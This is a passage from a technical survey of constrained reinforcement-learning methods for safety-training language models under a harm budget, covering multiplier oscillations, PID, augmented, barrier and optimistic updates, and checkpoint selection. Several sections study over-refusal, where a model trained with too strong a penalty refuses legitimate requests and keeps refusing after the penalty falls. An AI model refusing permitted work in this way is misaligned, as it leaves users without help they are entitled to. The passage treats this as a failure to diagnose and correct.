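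Correcting the scores made the model much safer on all three measures. The image-reading judge puts it at 12.6%, while the other two put it within the 10% budget. The human annotator agreed less with that judge than with Qwen3.8-Max, so the lower figures are more credible. Even so, the map can only align a scorer with the labels used to fit the map. If those labels miss some harmful responses, the budget will allow more harm than its stated limit.

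All these labels apply to short answers. The system prompt asked for fewer than 120 words, and the policy wrote no separate reasoning. A reasoning model might work out dangerous instructions in its reasoning and then refuse in its answer. Its developer would have to decide whether the cost covers the reasoning, and would probably need new labels, because a map fitted to short answers may not be accurate for long ones.

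## Swings between refusing and complying: causes and remedies

A dual update changes λ only after measured harm has risen above or fallen below the budget, and the model then needs more training steps to respond to the new penalty. Because of these delays, harm can overshoot the budget in both directions, and the model can alternate between complying too much and refusing too much.

### How a swing develops

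Suppose a model starts out too willing to help with harmful requests. Its harm rate is above the budget, so each dual update raises λ and the model begins to refuse more. Because λ keeps rising until the harm rate returns to the budget, it is at its peak at that point. The strong penalty then drives harm well below the budget, and the model starts refusing legitimate requests too. While harm is below the budget, λ falls, reaching its lowest point when harm has climbed back to the budget. The penalty is then too weak to keep harm from rising above the budget again.

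A small budget prolongs the refusing phase. With a budget of 10% and a step size of 0.5, a harm rate of 50% raises λ by 0.20 per step, but a harm rate of zero lowers it by only 0.05. If λ has overshot by 0.5, it takes 10 steps to come back down even when the model is completely harmless, and 50 steps if the budget is 2%.

### A simple model of the loop

Let x be the harm rate minus the budget, and let u be the multiplier minus the level that would hold harm at the budget. In each training step,

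x ← x − a·u
u ← u + η·x

where a is how far one unit of excess multiplier lowers the harm rate in one step. This is only an illustration. It treats the model's response as linear, and the value of a is an assumption.

The table uses a = 0.1, η = 0.5, a budget of 10% and a holding level of 1 for the multiplier. The dual update uses the new value of x.

| Step | Harm rate | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
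| 0 | 20% | 1.00 |
| 7 | 11% | 1.23 |
| 14 | 0% | 1.00 |
| 21 | 9% | 0.77 |
| 28 | 20% | 1.00 |

The cycle lasts about 28 steps, and the swings stay the same size. If both updates use the old values, each step multiplies the size of the swings by √(1 + aη), an increase of about 2.5%. The cycle then lasts about 29 steps, and the swings roughly double in size over each cycle. In a real run the growth would eventually stop, because neither the harm rate nor λ can go below zero.

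Whether the swings grow or stay the same size can depend on the order of two lines of code. Training loops often use the same batch of responses to update both λ and the policy. The swings stay the same size if the program updates λ first and then trains the policy with the new value, but they grow if it trains the policy first with the old value.

Adding a proportional term, K·x, to the multiplier shrinks the swings because the penalty then rises as soon as harm exceeds the budget and eases as soon as harm falls. With K = 1, the swings shrink by about 2.5% per step, which halves them each cycle, even when both updates use old values.

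The KL penalty has a similar effect, because for each value of λ it pulls the model toward a particular harm rate. In this example, the swings die out if the penalty closes more than 5% of the remaining gap to that rate at each step. Training without a KL penalty lacks this damping.

### What GRPO changes

Normalizing within a group could make the swings worse. The effects below are deductions from the algebra, not experimental findings.

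Under summed-reward normalization, the push against harm levels off as λ grows. While harm stays above the budget, λ keeps rising with little extra effect, and training later has to undo the whole increase. Suppose harm starts at 30%, with a budget of 10% and a step size of 0.5. If harm falls by 4 percentage points per step, λ rises by 0.30 before harm reaches the budget. If the limited push lets harm fall by only 1 point per step, λ rises by 1.05. Even if harm then dropped to zero, undoing the larger rise would take 21 steps, compared with 6 for the smaller one. Control engineers call this windup, and a cap on λ limits it.

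When all the rewards in a group tie, the penalty applies either at full strength or not at all. Training can then overshoot, as a room's temperature can when its thermostat only turns the heating fully on or off.

Per-objective normalization avoids the switch but gives extra weight to rare violations, so harm falls faster as it approaches a small budget and is more likely to drop below it.

Refusals can also outlast the penalty that caused them. If a model refuses a benign prompt almost every time, few groups contain an answer for GRPO to reinforce, so the model might keep refusing even after λ falls to 0.

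Smoothing the measured harm rate adds delay. With a moving average that gives each new batch a weight of 0.3, the steady cycle in the table instead grows, more than tripling in size about every 31 steps. Some smoothing may still be necessary because small batches are noisy. If the true harm rate is 10%, the rate measured on 32 independent responses has a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points.

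### PID control of the multiplier

The best evidence of such swings comes from simulated robots trained with PPO. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) studied robots that had to reach goals or press buttons while avoiding hazards. In one task with a four-legged robot, the cost and the multiplier oscillated throughout training, and the multiplier lagged the cost by a quarter of a cycle, as in the table above.

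They point out that the ordinary dual update is integral control, which sets the penalty from the accumulated error. Engineers usually combine it with two other terms in a PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller. Applied to a multiplier, this gives

λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂)

Here Δ is the latest cost minus the budget, and I is the running sum of Δ, kept at or above zero. ∂ is the increase in cost since the previous measurement, or zero if the cost fell, so it resists increases in cost without slowing decreases. Setting K_P and K_D to zero gives the ordinary dual update, with K_I as the step size.

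With K_I = 0.01, adding a proportional term with K_P = 1 damped the oscillations at all four cost limits tested, from 50 to 200. The derivative term prevented the cost from overshooting its limit. The integral term is still needed because it removes lasting violations.

Raising K_I alone also reduced the oscillations and eventually removed them. The loop model may explain this. If λ starts at the wrong level, the cost swings in proportion to √(a/η), so quadrupling the step size η halves the swings. But the robots earned less reward at high K_I. At K_I = 0.1 the penalty jumped between its extremes, whereas proportional control with K_I = 0.001 held it fairly steady and let the robot keep learning its task.

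Later results are less favorable to PID control. In *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) compared it with the ordinary update on navigation and speed-limit tasks, with ten runs per setting, and found neither method consistently better. With a cost limit of 25, a controller with proportional and integral terms averaged a cost of 29.8 on a two-legged walking robot, while the ordinary update averaged 22.6. On a four-legged robot, the controller averaged 18.6 and the ordinary update 27.8. They tested only one setting of the controller, so better tuning might have helped.

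*Safety-Gymnasium* (2023) warns, however, that too large a proportional or derivative gain in a PID controller can itself make the multiplier oscillate, and that the derivative term can overreact to noise. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between PID and ordinary multipliers, even after considerable tuning.

Spoor and colleagues also tested whether the multiplier needs to adapt at all. They trained models with 25 fixed weights between 0.1 and 10 on each task, and the best weight varied widely between tasks. On four navigation tasks, the ordinary update matched the best fixed weight twice and beat it twice. But they picked the best weight from a smoothed curve, and it sometimes missed the target badly. In one task with a limit of 25, it produced a cost of only 4.75, so fixed weights may perform better than the comparison suggests.

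*Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) addresses windup, in which the running sum of violations grows rapidly because the limit is tight and the starting policy is unsafe. It replaces the sum with a weighted average that gradually discards old violations. But the formula implies that once training settles, the average equals the current violation, so λ can stay above zero only if some violation remains. For example, if holding harm steady takes λ = 1.5 and the proportional and integral gains add up to 10, harm settles 15 points above the budget.

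### Augmented and barrier penalties

The augmented Lagrangian puts the quick response into the policy step. Dai, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Augmented Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty on the square of the violation, with strength σ. The effective weight on the cost becomes

max(0, λ + σ × (cost − budget))

With λ = 1 and σ = 5, the weight is 1.5 when harm is 10 points above the budget and 0.5 when it is 10 points below. The method, called APPO, therefore eases the penalty before the slower λ has come down. It also increases σ when violations stay too large.

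Among the methods that kept average cost under its limit, APPO earned or tied for the highest reward on seven of eight simulated robot tasks. The ordinary Lagrangian method also kept average cost under the limit on all eight. These final averages give little information about how much either method oscillated.

A barrier method has no separate multiplier, so no multiplier can lag behind. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, use a logarithmic penalty that grows as the cost approaches the limit. The weight on the cost is

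1 / (τ × remaining budget), up to a maximum of τ

where τ controls how sharply the penalty rises. With a harm budget of 10% and τ = 5, the weight is 2 at zero harm, 4 at 5% harm and 5 from 6% upward.

The drawback is that the penalty applies even to a model well within its budget. If a penalty weight of 2.5 is needed to balance the reward, harm settles at 2% instead of 10%, probably with more refusals than the operator intended. Raising τ to 50 makes harm settle at 9.2%, but the penalty then rises so steeply near the limit that it starts to resemble an on/off switch.

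PID, augmented and barrier penalties all work by changing the size of the penalty. Under summed-reward normalization, that size often has little effect on the advantages, so they can't be relied on to damp swings. Unscaled advantages or per-objective normalization would let them work.

### LACONIC: collapse under a length budget

GRPO produced a large swing in an experiment by Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), *LACONIC*, which trained small reasoning models on mathematics with a budget for average response length rather than harm. Very short answers are an easy way to meet a length budget, much as refusals are for a harm budget.

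The first cost tried was linear, (length − budget) / budget, which is negative for responses shorter than the budget. With a budget of 550 tokens, one 1.5B model's answers shrank to fewer than 10 tokens on average, and its training accuracy fell from 40% to 8%. The model later recovered, and its final benchmark accuracy was 37.2%, close to the 37.9% it had before training. Another model, trained with a larger budget, had a similar early collapse.

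According to Liu, Zhao and colleagues, the linear cost is to blame because it rewards shortening a response that is already within the budget. The on-off effect may have contributed, since LACONIC normalizes summed rewards and answers that are all correct earn the same reward. Their remedy is a clipped cost,

max( (length − budget) / budget, 0 )

which treats all responses within the budget alike. Training then stayed stable. The dual update still uses the average unclipped cost, so λ can fall when responses are short.

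Rectified Policy Optimization clips the harm cost in the same way, and a yes-or-no harm cost doesn't need clipping. Either way, a refusal and a safe, helpful answer have the same harm cost of zero, so the penalty doesn't favor the refusal.

LACONIC also caps λ so that a correct answer always scores higher than a wrong one, however long the correct answer is. This reasoning doesn't carry over to harm, because a harmful answer should score lower than a refusal even if it is very helpful. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a harm cost of either 0 or 1, the cap on a harm multiplier therefore has to be above 1.

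To test the size of the dual step, Liu, Zhao and colleagues trained DeepScaleR-1.5B, a small reasoning model, for 300 steps with a budget of 1,500 tokens. They averaged accuracy and length over four mathematics benchmarks.

| Dual step size | Cap on λ | Accuracy | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.3 | 47.6% | 2,055 tokens |
| 0.002 | 0.3 | 48.3% | 2,119 tokens |
| 0.01 | 0.3 | 48.2% | 2,123 tokens |
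| 0.01 | 0.15 | 48.2% | 2,106 tokens |

In LACONIC, a tenfold change in λ's step size made almost no difference to the final model, but all the step sizes tested were small. LACONIC trains the policy before updating λ from the same batch, an order that makes swings grow in the loop model. With a = 0.1 and a step size of 0.002, however, one cycle would take about 440 steps, longer than the whole run. The result therefore doesn't show that a step size of 0.5, which Han used for harm, would be equally safe.

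They also replaced the adaptive multiplier with fixed ones, this time with a budget of 1,000 tokens.

| Multiplier | Accuracy | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary GRPO) | 48.4% | 3,484 tokens |
| 0.001 | 46.8% | 3,396 tokens |
| 0.01 | 45.6% | 2,897 tokens |
| 0.05 | 41.5% | 1,528 tokens |
| Adaptive | 47.1% | 1,643 tokens |

The adaptive version beat the fixed multipliers of 0.001 and 0.01 on both measures. It wrote slightly longer answers than the version with a fixed multiplier of 0.05 but was 5.5 percentage points more accurate. One likely reason is that λ can return to zero once responses fit the budget, after which training is ordinary GRPO. The experiment tested only three positive fixed multipliers, none between 0.01 and 0.05.

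The smallest weight, λ = 0.001, also tests the on-off effect. In groups where every answer is correct, even this weight should push hard against excess length, yet the average length fell by less than 3%. Perhaps few groups had tied rewards, or the constant added to the denominator weakened the effect.

LACONIC proves that λ converges if the dual step is small enough. The proof assumes that training finds the best policy for each value of λ before λ changes again, and that this policy's average length changes smoothly with λ and never increases as λ increases. The first assumption removes the policy's lag, which is one of the two causes of swings. A second result bounds how much reward can be lost by using the clipped cost, but the bound is loose. With a budget of 2,000 tokens and a maximum length of about 4,000, it allows a loss of up to half the maximum reward.

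### Why the GRPO safety runs did not cycle

In the GRPO safety experiments of 2026, multipliers mostly settled, stuck at their cap, or fell to zero, largely because of how the experiments were designed.

A cycle occurs only if something raises harm again when λ is low. In Safe RLHF, the helpfulness reward can raise it because harmful answers are often the most helpful ones. Han's reward on harmful prompts is already a safety score, so it keeps pushing harm down even at λ = 0. In his run with a 20% budget, λ rose, then fell back to zero and stayed there without completing a cycle.

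The clinical agent had a safety budget of zero, so its safety multiplier could never come down. CARGO-VL made only 64 dual updates with a small step size, probably too few for a full cycle. In the driving experiment by Girgis and colleagues, the weight shifted from one constraint to another, which is not a swing between too much caution and too little.

Short runs could also miss a cycle. If the model responds a tenth as strongly as in the table (a = 0.01), one cycle takes 89 steps, but Han's main runs lasted only 80. A proper test would reward helpfulness on harmful prompts, set a budget that binds, and train for several hundred steps while tracking harmful compliance and over-refusal separately.

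### Optimistic updates

Much of the theory of constrained training guarantees only that the policies visited during training are good on average. But developers deploy a single model, and averaging the weights of many checkpoints doesn't give the average of their behavior. If the policy cycles between refusing and complying during training, the last model can be far from the harm budget even though the average is close to it.

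Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, keep the adaptive multiplier and change how it moves. In their language-model experiment, the dual update replaces the latest measurement g_t with

2g_t − g_{t−1}

If excess harm falls from 0.10 to 0.06, the update uses 0.02, as though the fall would continue, so the multiplier rises more slowly before harm reaches the budget. Summed over training, these updates amount to an ordinary dual update plus a proportional term with K_P = η, which in practice is close to PID control. In the loop model, this method cuts the growth of the swings from a doubling each cycle to about 4% when both updates use old values. If λ is updated first, the swings shrink.

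The full method also uses predictions in the policy step. Li, Ju and Shroff prove that its final policy and multiplier approach the optimum at a geometric rate. The proof requires a policy that stays strictly under the budget, bounded rewards, a KL penalty, exact averages, and a reference model that gives every response some minimum probability. For a neural network, they prove only that training ends near the optimum. The remaining distance depends on the error in each update and on the minimum probability. That probability is tiny for long responses, so the guarantee may be very loose.

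A choice between two actions illustrates the problem. One earns a reward of 1 but may be taken at most 30% of the time, which is how often the reference model already takes it. The starting model is therefore optimal, but ordinary updates moved away from this solution in growing swings, while optimistic updates converged to it. In a linear approximation near the solution, ordinary updates with the same settings would also converge if the dual update used the new policy, with the distance to the solution shrinking by about 1.5% per step.

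The language-model test used PPO, Alpaca-7B and the published Safe RLHF scorers. The optimistic version met the safety constraint and scored better than the ordinary method on both reward and safety. But Li, Ju and Shroff deliberately chose settings that would destabilize the ordinary method, including a dual step size of 0.5, compared with 0.01 to 0.04 in Safe RLHF. In Safe RLHF's published curve, λ came down once the model met the constraint. The test therefore shows that optimism helps an unstable run, but not that a well-tuned run needs it.

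### Fixed penalties

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* shares the objection to guarantees that hold only on average, but drops the dual update. It maximizes

E[r] − λ × max(E[c] − d, 0)

with a constant λ. For rewards between 0 and 1, its theorem states that a weight of at least 1/ε keeps the best policy's average cost within ε of the budget, at no loss of reward compared with the best policy that meets the budget exactly. Allowing an excess of 1 percentage point therefore takes a weight of 100.

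An operator doesn't need to know λ★ exactly, only a number that is safely larger. The multiplier λ★ is the most reward that one extra unit of budget can add, so under any fixed weight above it, a violation loses more to the penalty than it gains in reward.

Both results describe the best policy, which training still has to find. The penalty is fully on when the average cost exceeds the budget and fully off otherwise, so the model can jump back and forth across the limit. In the loop model with a = 0.01 and λ★ = 1, a fixed weight of 3 lowers harm by 2 points at each step when harm is above the budget and lets it rise by 1 point at each step when it is below, so harm stays within about 2 points of the budget. With a weight of 100, a single step taken above the budget would lower harm by 99 points, and the model would refuse everything. PPO's clipping would limit such a step, but so large a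 weight is still a poor way to hold a budget of 10%. Noise in small batches would also keep turning the penalty on and off.

In practice, *Certifiable Safe RLHF* uses a moderate penalty weight chosen by trying several values, not one set by the theorem, so some manual tuning is still needed. Human evaluators preferred its responses to Safe RLHF's 54% of the time for helpfulness and 59% for harmlessness. The method also replaced the cost model, so we can't tell whether the fixed penalty caused the improvement. The experiments used PPO. Under GRPO, a large fixed weight would run into the same limits as a large multiplier.

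### Choosing a checkpoint

Spoor and colleagues ask whether developers should worry about violations during training or simply deploy the best model that training produces. Deploying the best checkpoint is reasonable for language models, because users never see the other checkpoints and the multiplier λ is not part of the deployed model. In the table above, the checkpoints around steps 7 and 21 are close to the budget even though λ is at its extremes.

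The developer has to compare checkpoints on held-out prompts, both harmful and benign. Comparing many checkpoints on a small test favors lucky ones. If 20 checkpoints all have a true harm rate of 10%, the best of them on a test of 100 prompts will typically show a rate of about 5%. A second set of prompts, used only for the chosen checkpoint, gives a fairer estimate of its harm rate.
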